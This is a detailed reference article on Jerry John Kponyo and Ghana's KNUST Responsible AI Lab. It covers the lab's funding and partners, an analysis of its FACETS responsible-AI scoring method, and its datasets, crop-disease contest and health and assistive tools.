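# Jerry John Kponyo and the KNUST Responsible AI Lab

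## How the lab was founded, funded and organised

Jerry John Kponyo is a Ghanaian professor of engineering who founded and directs the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Lab (RAIL). The lab is part of a public university in Kumasi, the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST). RAIL began work in 2022. Its researchers build AI tools for farming, health care, electricity supply and people with disabilities. They also train students and advise governments on AI policy. Public agencies in Canada, Sweden, Germany, Britain and France have paid for most of the lab's known work.

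Kponyo came to AI from electrical engineering and communications networks. According to *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo*, a short biography from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), he has published more than 80 papers and has worked on intelligent systems and the internet of things (physical equipment with sensors and a network connection). At KNUST he headed the Electrical Engineering Department, became dean of the Faculty of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and then moved to the Vice-Chancellor's office as dean of quality assurance and planning. According to New America's *Jerry John Kponyo*, he also leads a research laboratory on emerging networks, and from 2016 to 2019 he taught business intelligence to postgraduates as a visiting professor at ESIGELEC in France.

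Kponyo already had experience running foreign-funded projects. He leads the KNUST Engineering Education Project (KEEP), a US$5.5 million World Bank project on digital development and energy. He also co-founded the Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa) with the Technical University of Munich, whose Institute for Ethics in AI (IEAI) runs the German side. IEAI's *Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa)* explains that the network brings researchers together through workshops and joint projects to study the ethical and social problems AI raises in Africa. RAIL grew directly out of KEEP. In *KNUST College of Engineering (Ghana) awarded CAD $1 Million grant*, the Association of African Universities reported the lab's founding grant as an award to the College of Engineering and KEEP.

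### The gap and the call for proposals

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, supplied the lab's first grant and the working definition of responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Development* defines responsible AI as designing, building and using AI systems that are "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". IDRC is concerned about bias, wider gender gaps, lost jobs and government surveillance. In 2023, IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* used "ethical, inclusive and sustainable", and IDRC has since replaced the vaguer "ethical" with "safe" and "rights-based".

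RAIL set out to address a shortage of people in the region who could build AI systems. In *Responsible artificial intelligence lab*, the funder, IDRC, traced the shortage partly to weak undergraduate and postgraduate programmes at technical universities, and it asked for research and innovation "with a focus on women". In IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading talent development*, Kponyo described the remedy as degree programmes, short courses and research, along with field data collection because the region also lacked African datasets.

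RAIL's funding came from AI4D Africa, a five-year, CAD 20 million programme that IDRC and the Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency (Sida) launched in 2020. The programme paid for three policy research hubs, nearly 100 local projects and three laboratories at public universities, including RAIL. The other two laboratories were CITADEL in Burkina Faso, which served French-speaking countries, and one that joined two Tanzanian institutions to serve English-speaking Africa.

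At KNUST, the dean of electrical and computer engineering, Abdul-Rahman Ahmed, assembled a team to answer the call, with help from the university's grants office. The university listed eleven members, including specialists who still run the lab's research themes. Their 2020 proposal almost went unfunded. KNUST reported that Kponyo, speaking during a later visit by IDRC's Matthew Smith, recalled that reviewers liked the proposal but "the funding available at the time was not sufficient". Smith and his colleagues then looked for a partner and found GIZ, Germany's development agency.

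KNUST announced the award on 30 January 2022. KEEP's *A CAD $1 Million Grant Has Been Awarded* (2022) describes a three-year plan for the lab to run short courses and a master's programme in data science and machine learning, support doctoral research, and advise on policy. The inception workshop was held in the university's Great Hall on 5 May 2022. According to KNUST, Kponyo spoke there about using AI in computing, biomedicine, agriculture and ecology, building closer ties between public universities and companies, and supporting the most vulnerable communities in Ghana, Senegal, Cape Verde and The Gambia. The lab's current mission statement, in the Responsible AI Lab's *THE RAIL STORY*, is broader. It aims to improve the quality of life by promoting "ethical, sustainable, and inclusive AI innovations".

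### The grants

KNUST announced CAD 1 million in funding for the lab, while IDRC's project page gives CAD 550,800 over 32 months. The university's figure is higher because it covers both IDRC and GIZ. Kponyo thanked them for "jointly funding" the lab, and his account of the 2020 proposal explains why two funders were needed. If the total was exact, GIZ contributed about CAD 449,200, but neither the announcement nor the project page gives its share. GIZ's contribution came through FAIR Forward, an initiative it runs for Germany's development ministry, as BMZ's *Artificial intelligence for development cooperation* sets out.

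AI4D's second phase is much larger. IDRC announced it around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as a partnership worth nearly CAD 70 million with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). According to FCDO's *Annual Review* (2025), the budget was £63.6 million by April 2025, with Britain due to pay £53 million, and the programme was to run until March 2029 and cover Asia as well as Africa. RAIL names IDRC, FCDO and GIZ as the funders of its own second phase but gives no amount. The closest comparison is the University of Rwanda's new laboratory, which IDRC's *AI4D-FCDO Labs* lists at CAD 1 million over 48 months, though RAIL may have received more or less.

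Two further British-backed grants changed the lab's role. After consultants from Genesis Analytics evaluated the first phase, the funders concluded, among other things, that AI4D should do more to connect the people it funded. They gave RAIL a grant to coordinate the programme's laboratories, by then twelve in eleven countries. ACEIoT's *AI4D Labs Network Discusses Partnership for Inter-Lab Collaboration on AI* describes one resulting event, a one-day workshop in Rwanda that Kponyo helped facilitate, where 23 delegates compared results and difficulties. FCDO's office in Ghana separately funds policy work. According to the Responsible AI Lab's *British High Commissioner to Ghana visits RAIL KNUST* (2025), Kponyo told the High Commissioner in April 2025 that RAIL was carrying out two of the High Commission's initiatives, a science-reporting scheme for journalists and the consultations on Ghana's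 national AI strategy.

On 15 January 2025, the French Embassy and the French Development Agency (AFD) committed €1.03 million to Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development (AI4SD), a project that Kponyo leads, according to the Responsible AI Lab's *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development (AI4SD) Project Unveiled*. Ghana's Atomic Energy Commission, Université Paris-Saclay and the French research centre CNRS are also partners, but the lab's announcement does not give each partner's share of the money. MyJoyOnline described AI4SD as a ten-month project, but it was still holding events well into 2026.

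| Funder | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRC, through AI4D Africa (with Sida) | CAD 550,800 | 32 months; announced January 2022, since completed | Founding the lab |
| GIZ, through FAIR Forward | Not stated; about CAD 449,200 by subtraction | First phase, from 2022 | Co-funding the lab |
| IDRC, FCDO and GIZ | Not stated | Second phase; AI4D itself runs from 2024 to March 2029 | Research, training and policy |
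| AI4D second phase | Not stated | Awarded by April 2025 | Coordinating the AI4D laboratories |
| FCDO's Ghana office | Not stated | Under way by April 2025 | Policy work |
| French Embassy and AFD | €1.03 million | From January 2025; first described as ten months | AI4SD |

The table excludes one much larger sum, €12 million, which no French or KNUST document confirms. *France backs Ghana's AI future with €12m investment at KNUST* (Boateng, 2026), a contributor's article on the news site GhanaWeb, reported on 21 February 2026 that France and its partners had launched a second phase of AI4SD worth that amount over three years. Several accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Four days earlier, *AI4SD Marks First Anniversary, showcases AI Innovation for Sustainable Dev’t in Ghana* (Amoh, 2026), a Ghana News Agency report, covered an anniversary event in Accra. The four people in Boateng's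 photograph all took part in that event, and the ambassador's remarks are nearly the same in both articles, but Amoh mentioned neither a launch nor €12 million. According to News Ghana's *KNUST’s One-Year-Old AI Project Is Already Treating Sick Crops and Dirty Water*, KNUST's Vice-Chancellor, Rita Akosua Dickson, was still asking funders at the anniversary to commit to a second phase.

The university's own accounts do not support the claim either. In April 2026, Dickson put KNUST's new international research funding since November at just over US$2.3 million (Mensah, 2026, *KNUST secures US$2.3 million funding for research activities*). That total covers grants that staff won in competition, so it might exclude an agreement between governments. Even so, it would have been odd to leave out a French award more than five times as large. Until a funder confirms the €12 million, it is best treated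 as an error or a hoped-for sum reported as fact.

### Themes, staff and satellite labs

RAIL divides its research by field of use. Henry Nunoo-Mensah leads the work on health, Eric Tutu Tchao leads agriculture, Francis Kemausuor leads energy and Justice Owusu Agyemang leads assistive technology. Eunice Akyereko Adjei heads a programme for women in technology. All but Agyemang were on the team that KNUST named in January 2022. The lab also lists an operations coordinator, an accountant, a communications officer and an administrator for the network of AI4D laboratories. In January 2025 Kponyo counted a wider group of more than 50 research fellows, eight doctoral candidates and six master's students, but he did not say how many of the fellows the lab employed.

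The lab's partners outside Ghana have changed. In January 2022 KNUST promised computing, training and research support to Senegal's Université Alioune Diop in Bambey, the University of Cape Verde and The Gambia Technical Training Institute. Kponyo thanked all three at the inception workshop in May. IDRC's project page lists only Ghana, Senegal and Cape Verde. When Kponyo's team toured the satellite labs in late 2023, the Senegalese partner was Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar, and he described the consortium as three universities, with no Gambian member. The Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL Strengthens Collaboration with Satellite Labs in Cabo Verde and Senegal* does not explain either change.

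Cape Verde is the satellite with the clearest results. During the 2023 tour the partners opened a furnished laboratory there, the Responsible and Smart Solutions Lab, and the country's president spoke at the accompanying workshop. The laboratory's head, Arlindo Veiga, remains on RAIL's staff list, which has no Senegalese counterpart. In its mission statement, RAIL now aims to influence policy only in Ghana and Cape Verde. Senegal may no longer need the arrangement, since FCDO counts two AI4D laboratories there in their own right and none in Cape Verde, but neither the funder nor RAIL has given this explanation.

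### Foreign money and African control

The lab depended on Canadian, Swedish and German grants when it organised the trip to the Cape Verde workshop, where Kponyo and the other speakers called on Africans to take responsibility for their own affairs and to use AI for the common good. ECOSOC lists IDRC, FCDO, the French Embassy and GIZ as the lab's sponsors, and no Ghanaian body.

In January 2022 Kponyo called the first grant a mustard seed from which many initiatives could grow. He used the image again in Cape Verde ("we will grow into the biggest tree") and when RAIL hosted AI4D's planning workshop in Accra in February 2024. It has described the lab's growth well, as RAIL has added funders, fellows and a coordinating role across eleven countries. But that growth has come from more grants, and the lab still needs a new donor every two or three years, so it is not yet self-sustaining.

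At a conference in Kigali in 2023, Kponyo said that donors were there to provide examples of what AI could do for key sectors, after which governments "must prioritise" the technology and "make budget allocations". According to MyJoyOnline, he thinks the gains will last only if they are funded by money the investments themselves generate. His argument implies that foreign funding is temporary and that Ghana's treasury or paying customers must eventually replace it. There is little sign so far that either has done so for RAIL.

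It is harder to judge how far the funders steer the work. AI4SD arranges its themes under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a framework that donors favour, but one theme is a distinctly local concern, the damage that illegal gold mining does to Ghana's rivers. The policy work is more delicate. When a British ministry pays a Ghanaian laboratory to help with consultations on Ghana's own AI strategy, the ministry may influence the agenda even if all the participants are Ghanaian. FCDO's review presents local leadership as a principle of the programme, and nothing in it suggests that FCDO dictated any content.

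The risk of a donor leaving is easier to document. According to the Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL KNUST HOSTS AI4D AFRICA PHASE 2 WORKSHOP*, the US development agency USAID sent people to the Accra workshop. USAID also agreed to help pay for an AI4D computing initiative, but by April 2025 FCDO was referring to USAID's involvement in the past tense. RAIL appears not to have had American funding to lose, but any of its own funders could also withdraw.

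As of late 2026, AI4D is the lab's most secure source of support. The programme is funded until March 2029, though RAIL's own grant could end sooner. French support is less secure. KNUST College of Engineering's *RAIL KNUST and DATAiA, Université Paris-Saclay Sign MoU at FEF-AI4SD Paris Conference* reports that Kponyo said at the 2026 conference that it would be a shame not to continue AI4SD, which suggests that he had not secured the €12 million. Thomas Dumont of the French foreign ministry said that France was "pleased to have supported this initiative" and, according to KNUST, that it remained committed to partnerships of this kind. At the conference, RAIL and DATAIA, Paris-Saclay's AI institute, signed an agreement on joint research, student exchanges and shared supervision. Neither of KNUST's reports on the signing mentions any funding for it.

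## How the FACETS framework scores an AI project

FACETS is a method for scoring how responsibly a team has built an AI system, and was one of the first things RAIL produced with its founding grant. Kponyo presented it at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in the United States on 7 October 2022, five months after the lab's inception workshop. He described the difficulty of comparing systems. Most people who write about responsible AI agree that systems should be fair, accountable and safe, but that agreement does not help a health ministry choose between two diagnostic tools whose makers both promise fairness. According to RAIL, Kponyo said that "a quantitative measure limits subjectivity in evaluating AI solutions", and called for a measure of how responsible a system should be and an agreed framework for comparing systems worldwide.

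He mentioned FACETS alongside ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility. ISO 26000 gives organisations guidance but not a score, so he could not have used it to make the comparisons he had in mind.

Kponyo asked users of FACETS to credit three laboratories: RAIL, CITADEL in Burkina Faso and the University of Dodoma in Tanzania. But a year later, MyJoyOnline described the framework as KNUST's own work.

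### The questions and the scorecard

FACETS stands for fairness, accountability, confidentiality, ethics, transparency and safety. RAIL's accounts of Kponyo's talks list these six values without defining them, and "ethics" is hard to separate from the other five. The scoring is organized by four stages of a project's life rather than by these values. The designers call the stages envision, data, model and deployment.

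In the envision stage, a team decides what problem to solve and whom to involve. RAIL's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo shares insights on Ethical AI in Ghana* describes a talk in Accra in which Kponyo illustrated good practice with the lab's own projects. Before installing an AI-run electricity mini-grid in an island community, RAIL's team asked residents for their views and obtained permission from the energy ministry and local leaders. His example for deployment was RAIL's support app for victims of partner violence, who can hide the app on their phones and log in anonymously, which protects their confidentiality and safety. He did not give either project a score.

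The fullest description of the procedure comes from a workshop that Kponyo and two junior colleagues ran for the AI4D network of laboratories. According to RAIL's *AI4D Network of Labs Workshop on FACETS Framework*, developers answer a set of questions at each stage. A scoring guide, the Scorecard Rubrics, converts their answers into a score for that stage. Each stage has a fixed weight. At the end, the developers receive a green badge if the project meets the ethical standard and a red one if it needs improvement. Kponyo said the questions dealt with bias in the data, "feature dependencies" (presumably how far a model relies on particular inputs), human involvement in decisions, and accountability for the model.

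Developers also use model cards, which RAIL says describe each evaluation stage in detail to help them assess their projects. The cards at the workshop seem to have served a different purpose from most model cards, which briefly record an AI system's training data, intended use and test results. RAIL does not say whether developers also record their answers, or the evidence for them, on the cards.

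RAIL's pages on FACETS don't give an outsider enough detail to repeat an assessment. They leave out the questions, the rubrics and the score that separates green from red, and they cite no research paper. In a lecture at Georgia Tech, Kponyo named a governing document, "FACETS Responsible AI Framework", but RAIL's report of the lecture doesn't link to it. MyJoyOnline's coverage of a talk he gave in New Orleans includes the address of an online FACETS tool. IDRC lists only one output from the lab's first grant, an untitled KNUST report.

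### The arithmetic

Kponyo gave the weights at Georgia Tech as 30% for envision, 20% for data, 25% for model and 25% for deployment. He repeated them in an online lecture in January 2023, and Musa Ibrahim, a research assistant at RAIL, presented the same figures at the AI4D workshop. RAIL's reports of these events include no explanation of why envision should count one and a half times as much as data.

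RAIL has not published the rule for combining the four stage scores. Since the weights add up to 100%, the likeliest rule is a weighted sum:

Total = (0.30 × envision) + (0.20 × data) + (0.25 × model) + (0.25 × deployment)

At the workshop, research intern Fredrica Afia Birago presented a completed project called Afropalm, which had scored 80% on envision and 92% on data. The table compares Afropalm with an invented project that does well until its release.

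| Stage | Weight | Afropalm: score | Afropalm: points | Invented project: score | Invented project: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envision | 30% | 80% | 24 | 90% | 27 |
| Data | 20% | 92% | 18.4 | 90% | 18 |
| Model | 25% | Not reported | Unknown | 90% | 22.5 |
| Deployment | 25% | Not reported | Unknown | 20% | 5 |
| Total | 100% | | 42.4 of a possible 50 | | 72.5 of 100 |

Afropalm scored a higher percentage on data but earned fewer points for it because data has the smallest weight. Its 42.4 points are a good result for half the assessment, but the other half could add up to 50 more, for a maximum of 92.4. RAIL called the project complete but, oddly, reported only two of its four scores.

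Birago's other examples are less informative. I-SEE, a device for people with visual impairments, was "still in the Envision stage at 68%". If 68% is a score, it is worth 20.4 points out of 30, but it could equally be the share of the stage that the team had finished. RAIL reported no figure for I-Wheel, an AI-enabled wheelchair that was still in development.

### Who has used it

ChatGPT is the best-known system that RAIL has assessed with FACETS. RAIL's *Quantitative Approach to Measuring Responsible AI* (2023) advertised a 90-minute online seminar for 24 January 2023 with the chatbot as its case study. According to RAIL's report of the event, Henry Nunoo-Mensah, then the lab's programmes coordinator, took the audience through the assessment step by step. The report includes no score.

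ChatGPT was an awkward choice for a method that relies on developers' answers. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's full training data, and an outsider cannot know whom the company consulted when planning it. The envision and data stages together carry half the weight. Anyone scoring a commercial product from outside must guess many of the answers for those stages or leave them blank, and RAIL has not said which Nunoo-Mensah did.

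In November 2023 Kponyo asked for as many laboratories as possible to adapt the framework, use it "and then give us feedback", according to Homebase TV's *RAIL-KNUST calls for collaborations to test framework for responsible use* (2023). He repeated the request to the AI4D laboratories at the workshop. RAIL also has a separate project to refine FACETS. Its project page, *FACET Framework*, describes a plan for the AI4D laboratories to score their own innovations together, then use the results to improve the method and promote it more widely. The page lists no results so far.

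There is little sign that the method has spread beyond the AI4D laboratories. RAIL has not named an outside company, ministry or university that uses FACETS, nor has it published feedback from one. FCDO's annual review of AI4D credits RAIL with "developing a responsible AI framework" but does not name FACETS, and it lists the framework among projects with Google and the French Embassy. If this framework is FACETS, Kponyo presented it more than two years before the embassy announced its grant.

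### How objective the score is

At Georgia Tech, Kponyo made the modest claim that a number "limits" subjectivity, and it has some force. When every team answers the same questions at the same four points, nobody can skip the data stage unnoticed. A team can also use a low stage score to decide where to look for problems, and a lab can use repeated scores to follow a project over time. By January 2023 he was claiming that FACETS provided "an objective and fair assessment" of the laboratories' innovations, which is much harder to defend.

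The weights are judgements, and they can decide which of two projects comes out ahead. Suppose one team consults widely but has patchy data, and scores 90% on envision, 60% on data and 70% on each of the other two stages. A second team consults less but collects better data, and scores 60% on envision, 90% on data, and 70% and 75% on the other two. Under the FACETS weights, the first team wins by 74 to 72.25. If all four stages counted equally, the second would win by 73.75 to 72.5. Such a reversal would matter to any funder who used FACETS to rank applicants. RAIL could defend its weights, perhaps by arguing that a badly conceived project can't be repaired later, but that would still be a judgement about what matters most.

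A weighted sum also lets good work at one stage make up for a serious failure at another. The invented project in the table scores 20% on deployment and still totals 72.5. That low score could mean that the app exposes the people it was meant to protect, and careful planning would not undo that harm. If the project had scored 20% on data instead, its total would have been 76, because data has a lower weight. A project that scored zero on deployment could still reach 75 with full marks at every other stage.

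Other ways of combining scores penalize a low stage score more heavily. Multiplying the stage scores together, each raised to the power of its weight, would lower the invented project's total to about 62, and using the lowest stage score as the total would lower it to 20. The *RAI Maturity Assessment Tool*, a self-assessment from the mobile phone industry's trade association, GSMA, lets users claim a level on a topic only if they meet all the criteria for that level and every level below it. RAIL could similarly withhold the green badge from any project that fails even one stage. It has not published its rule for awarding badges, so it may already do this.

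Developers who score their own projects have a reason to be generous, particularly when a green badge might impress a funder. Even an honest team may overlook a problem it missed while building the system. The refinement project does not solve this, because the participating laboratories will be scoring innovations from their own network, and three of them share the credit for FACETS. Joint scoring might help if one laboratory marked another's work, but RAIL has not said that this will happen.

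The most useful evidence would come from having separate teams score the same project independently. If one team gave Afropalm's data 92% and another gave it 60%, the score would mostly reflect who had done the scoring. RAIL has reported no such test. The World Privacy Forum, a research group that studies data and privacy, found in *Risky Analysis* that tools for measuring AI risks could create "a false sense of confidence" unless someone also evaluated the tools. For now, a FACETS score is best read as a team's structured account of its own project.

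The workshop produced two proposals for change. One was to add recommendations so that developers would learn how to fix the problem behind a low score. The other was to evaluate gender as a way of removing bias. The omission of gender is surprising in a method that begins with fairness, especially as IDRC had asked RAIL for research with a focus on women. RAIL has not reported adopting either proposal.

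### An assessment without a total

In June 2024 RAIL's German funder, GIZ's FAIR Forward initiative, published a different method, developed with experts from Africa and Asia and the algorithm-auditing firm Eticas. *Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) describes a process based on conversation. Assessors first read the project's documents and hold a scoping call of 30 to 45 minutes to find the likely weak points. About two weeks later they spend 90 to 120 minutes on 10 to 12 questions adapted to the project, ideally with some of its intended users present. They then write a report of three to five pages that lists the risks in order of urgency and recommends who should do what, and by when.

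This method produces no overall score, and its statistical checks for fairness feed into the list of risks. In one trial, on software that estimates coffee harvests from farmers' photographs, the assessors suspected that the data left out farmers without smartphones and under-represented women. Such gaps could also lower a FACETS data score, but the team could not learn from the percentage alone which farmers were missing.

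The two methods also differ on who should ask the questions. A team may use GIZ's method to assess its own project, but Martín Zamorano and colleagues strongly recommend outside assessors, because people close to a project find it harder to raise uncomfortable subjects. Zamorano's group tested the method in 2023 on seven projects in six countries, including a system for detecting cashew disease in Ghana.

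They acknowledge that it requires trained assessors and a good deal of time, which small organisations may not have, and that a single assessment covers only one point in a project's life. The trials mainly covered systems that learn from labelled examples, so its value for generative AI such as ChatGPT is uncertain. A funder also can't use the reports to rank 50 applicants, the kind of comparison Kponyo wanted to make possible. FACETS would be quicker and cheaper for that purpose if its scores meant the same thing from one team to the next.

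AI4D also pays for a separate laboratory, LEPSAI, to help African developers expand their projects responsibly, and by April 2025 it was supporting 13 of them. FCDO reported that LEPSAI had equipped its mentors with tools "such as GIZ's responsible AI audit tool", though GIZ insists that its method is not an audit. The mentors may also have received other tools, but FCDO did not mention FACETS, which laboratories funded by AI4D had created. LEPSAI is also due to produce its own framework for putting responsible AI into practice, according to IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI*.

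FCDO added that it knew of no literature on how such mentoring tools work in practice, "certainly not in the African context", although GIZ had described its seven trials ten months earlier. FCDO also recommended offering the AI4D laboratories a shorter version of the mentoring, so LEPSAI's mentors may eventually question RAIL about its own projects.

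## What the lab has produced: datasets, tools and trained people

RAIL's researchers argue that AI systems trained on foreign data often fail in Africa. In a short comment article, *We need Afrocentric datasets for inclusive AI growth*, Kponyo, Kemausuor and colleagues call a lack of good data a key obstacle to AI on the continent. They want data on farming, health and energy that reflect African experiences. Three of the five authors lead RAIL's research on those subjects.

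A model learns the patterns in its training examples. If those examples include only leaves from American farms, they may not show a disease common in Ghana, or the model may mistake a healthy local variety for a sick plant. Emmanuel Ahene, a KNUST computer scientist, made the same point at RAIL's 2023 conference, according to MyJoyOnline. Two literature reviews support him. *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa* found that studies repeatedly linked the shortage of African data to weaker performance in Africa, and *Between the hype and harm* found that the shortage raised the risk of wrong diagnoses in health care. GIZ (2025) also called for more open, standardised African datasets, though it funds some of RAIL's work and so has a stake in the argument.

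The big technology companies' language models consistently underperform in African languages. Nyalleng Moorosi doubts that data alone can fix this, and argues in *Better data sets won't solve the problem* (2024) that Africans need to develop the AI themselves. RAIL is trying to both produce data and develop AI, so its datasets matter partly for what local developers can build with them.

### Three datasets

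According to FCDO, RAIL created three new datasets in the year to March 2025, half the total for the whole AI4D programme. They cover Ghanaian accents, crops grown under solar panels, and crop diseases. FCDO did not give their sizes, which makes the count hard to interpret, since 200 recordings and 20,000 would each count as one dataset.

For the accent dataset, RAIL recorded native and non-native English speakers in various regions of Ghana reading the same three scripts. Because the words are the same, researchers can rule out vocabulary as the cause of any difference between two speakers, which helps when training software to tell accents apart. FCDO also recommends the recordings for speech recognition, but they are less suited to that because the three scripts contain few of the words that a patient or farmer might use, and people speak differently when they read aloud. Developers could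 still use the recordings to check whether an existing speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some Ghanaian accents than with others.

The solar dataset comes from a field in Tamale, in northern Ghana, where researchers grew tomatoes, peppers and garden eggs (a kind of aubergine) under raised solar panels. This practice, called agrivoltaics, produces food and electricity on the same land. A project funded by the US National Academy of Sciences installed the equipment, and RAIL supported the research. The lab's *Agrivoltaics in Ghana* reports preliminary findings that the method could help crops withstand harsh climates, but it gives no crop yields. To show a benefit, the researchers would need to grow the same crops in open ground nearby, preferably over several seasons. Results from one field in the dry north would still not show how well the method would work in Ghana's wetter south.

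RAIL built the crop disease dataset with GIZ, the Ministry of Food and Agriculture and the ministry's plant protection directorate. MyJoyOnline reported that it includes images of healthy and diseased leaves at different stages of growth. The version RAIL released for a contest covers corn, peppers and tomatoes from Ghanaian farms. Zindi, the African data science platform that hosted the contest, says in *Ghana Crop Disease Detection Challenge* (2024) that each training image has labelled boxes marking the diseases, and a single image may show several. Anyone may reuse the images if they credit the source.

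At the contest's closing event, Akua Tiwaa Sebe, an official from the plant protection directorate, listed limited geographic diversity, farmer fatigue and scarce resources as difficulties in collecting such data, according to KNUST. If most of the images come from a few districts, a model may do well there and poorly elsewhere, which is the same problem RAIL sees in foreign data.

Other Ghanaian teams had already done similar work when the lab called its dataset a pioneering initiative. In *CCMT* (2023), Mensah, Akoto-Adjepong and colleagues had published images of crop pests and diseases from local farms. Darlington Akogo, who heads the company KaraAgro AI and advises RAIL, said in June 2023 that his own team's collection held 250,000 items (Responsible AI Lab, *RAIL KNUST advocates for Digital Interventions for Smallholder Farmers*).

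FCDO counted 513 downloads of RAIL's datasets, against a programme target of 400. The figure combines all three datasets and does not measure how they were used. Many of the downloads may have come from entrants to the contest, which was held that year, because they needed the crop images.

### What the crop disease contest tested

RAIL and GIZ ran the contest from October to December 2024. Entrants had to build a model that could find diseases in photographs and run on an entry-level smartphone. Only citizens of African countries could enter. Zindi lists 2,210 people who joined and 344 who were active.

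A model had to name each disease and draw a box around it. Zindi scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a match. For example, if both boxes are 10 units square and the model's box is 3 units too far to the right, the overlap is 70 and the total area is 130, so the score is 0.54 and the box passes. If the box is 4 units off, the score falls to 0.43 and it fails. Zindi then used mean average precision, which is higher when a model finds many diseased areas with few false alarms. The measure averages the results across diseases, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

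The organisers also warned that the test images might contain diseases absent from the training images. This is a realistic problem on a farm. An ordinary detector can only label diseases it was trained on, so it will either miss a new one or give it the wrong name. A cautiously designed tool would need a way to alert the farmer when it cannot identify the problem.

Zindi required winning entries to include an explanation, such as a heat map of the parts of the photograph that most influenced the result. An agronomist could use the map to catch a model that was responding to the soil instead of the leaf. Entrants had to use software suited to phones, but the time limits (nine hours for training and three for making predictions) applied to a T4, a graphics processor designed for data centres. A model that met these limits could still run slowly on a cheap phone.

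Ronny Polle and Adeyinka Sotunde won first prize, 65,000 cedis (about US$4,000). Stefan Strydom came second and Raphael Laibuni Kiminya third. Two days after the contest closed, Kiminya posted his method under the title Zindi's *5th Place Solution* (2024), so Zindi presumably removed two higher entries when it checked the code. His method included test-time augmentation, which runs a model on several altered copies of each photograph and combines the results. This tends to improve accuracy but multiplies the computation a farmer's phone would have to do.

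### From a photograph to advice for a farmer

RAIL's plant disease detector is meant to identify the disease, recommend a remedy and explain it to farmers in a local language. Kponyo said in June 2023 that the lab had developed the detector "with the farmers from scratch" (Responsible AI Lab). He later told the Ghana Broadcasting Corporation that assessing conditions on a farm had once taken weeks and now took seconds (Kakraba, *KNUST RAIL project harnesses AI to tackle challenges in Ghana*). He gave no accuracy figures in that interview for this or any other tool.

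Each step can go wrong. If the diagnosis and the delivery of the advice were each correct 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, a farmer would get a correct diagnosis and correct advice about 81% of the time. The language step is difficult because many Ghanaian languages have little digital text or speech to learn from. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), written by Kponyo and 20 co-authors, surveys the available resources.

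A model can also perform much worse on a phone in a field than on a set of test images. In *Assessing a mobile-based deep learning model for plant disease surveillance* (2018), researchers put a model for cassava diseases on a Samsung phone. An expert chose 40 leaves for each of three kinds of damage, half with mild symptoms and half with pronounced ones. The model had reached a mean average precision of 94% on its test images. But on real-world photographs and video, its recall, the share of the disease present that it found, fell by almost half, even for pronounced symptoms. RAIL's contest images come from real farms, which should narrow the gap, but measuring it would require a trial with farmers using their own phones.

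The Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL Showcases Transformative Impact at Ghana Digital Innovation Week 2025* quotes Matthew Cobbinah, a doctoral scholar at the lab, as saying that the winning models work offline and give "actionable insights directly to our smallholder farmers". He did not say how many farmers use them. The contest rules offered the winners only a chance to publish with RAIL and to work on "paths towards implementing the solutions", so the detector is best described as a prototype that farmers helped to design.

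### Tools for hospitals and disabled people

SignTalk is meant to let deaf patients and their doctors talk without an interpreter. The patient signs, and the software turns the signs into speech. The doctor answers aloud, and an on-screen avatar signs the reply. Neither person can easily check the translation, so if the avatar mistranslates a dose or a "not", the doctor may never know. RAIL would need to test SignTalk with deaf patients and qualified interpreters before a hospital relied on it, and Kponyo mentioned no such test to Kakraba.

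He also told Kakraba that the lab was using AI to generate MRI images from CT scans. This could lower costs where MRI is expensive and, he said, speed up the diagnosis of conditions such as brain tumours. However, the two machines measure different things. CT records how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. MRI uses a magnetic field and radio waves to pick up signals from hydrogen, mostly in water and fat, and can distinguish soft tissues that look alike on CT.

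This kind of model typically learns from patients who have had both scans. Given a new CT scan, it predicts what the matching MRI would look like. If a tumour has left no trace on the CT scan, the model will probably draw healthy tissue. It can also draw an abnormality that does not exist. Either image could look convincing to a doctor.

Generated images need clinical validation before clinicians use them in patient care. Researchers would compare them with real MRI scans of the same patients and count the tumours the model missed or invented. A high average similarity would not be enough, because a small tumour takes up very little of the image. Researchers should also check whether radiologists do better with the generated image than with the CT scan alone. The model adds no new measurements of the patient, so it can help only by making something already in the CT scan easier to see.

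KNUST's work on stroke may be closer to clinical use. In November 2026 Kponyo said that university researchers were testing AI on brain scans from Ghanaian patients to help hospitals with few radiologists, according to Ghana MMA's *KNUST launches AI winter school to advance responsible healthcare innovation in Africa* (2026). He warned that medical AI would serve Ghanaians poorly if its training data did not represent them. Using local scans partly addresses that concern. But testing on scans comes before a trial in which doctors use the results to treat patients. Ghana MMA also credits the work to KNUST researchers without naming RAIL.

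RAIL's assistive devices include the I-Wheel wheelchair and I-SEE, a white cane that tells blind users about their surroundings in local languages. Neither was finished at the time of the FACETS workshop, but Kakraba describes I-SEE as developed, possibly because the two accounts date from different points in the project. Safety matters most for both devices, since a cane that misses one open drain can injure its user even if it describes everything else correctly.

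### What AI4SD set out to do

The French-funded AI4SD project continues much of this work. The Responsible AI Lab lists seven areas of interest: agriculture, health, energy, education, illegal mining, inclusivity and AI-powered innovations. According to MyJoyOnline, Kponyo's team secured land at Anwomaso, in the Ashanti Region, to test the lab's tools. Trials there could provide the evidence missing from the leaf contest if the lab compared harvests on plots farmed with and without its tools. MyJoyOnline gave no harvest results.

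Kponyo also wants AI to help clean rivers polluted by illegal mining. AI might locate pollution or help run a treatment plant, but someone would still have to remove the contaminants. Kponyo's team is also trying to predict rainfall by combining indigenous knowledge with data from Ghana's Meteorological Agency, according to Kakraba. Checking whether the combined forecast is more accurate than the agency's own over a few planting seasons would be a fairly cheap test.

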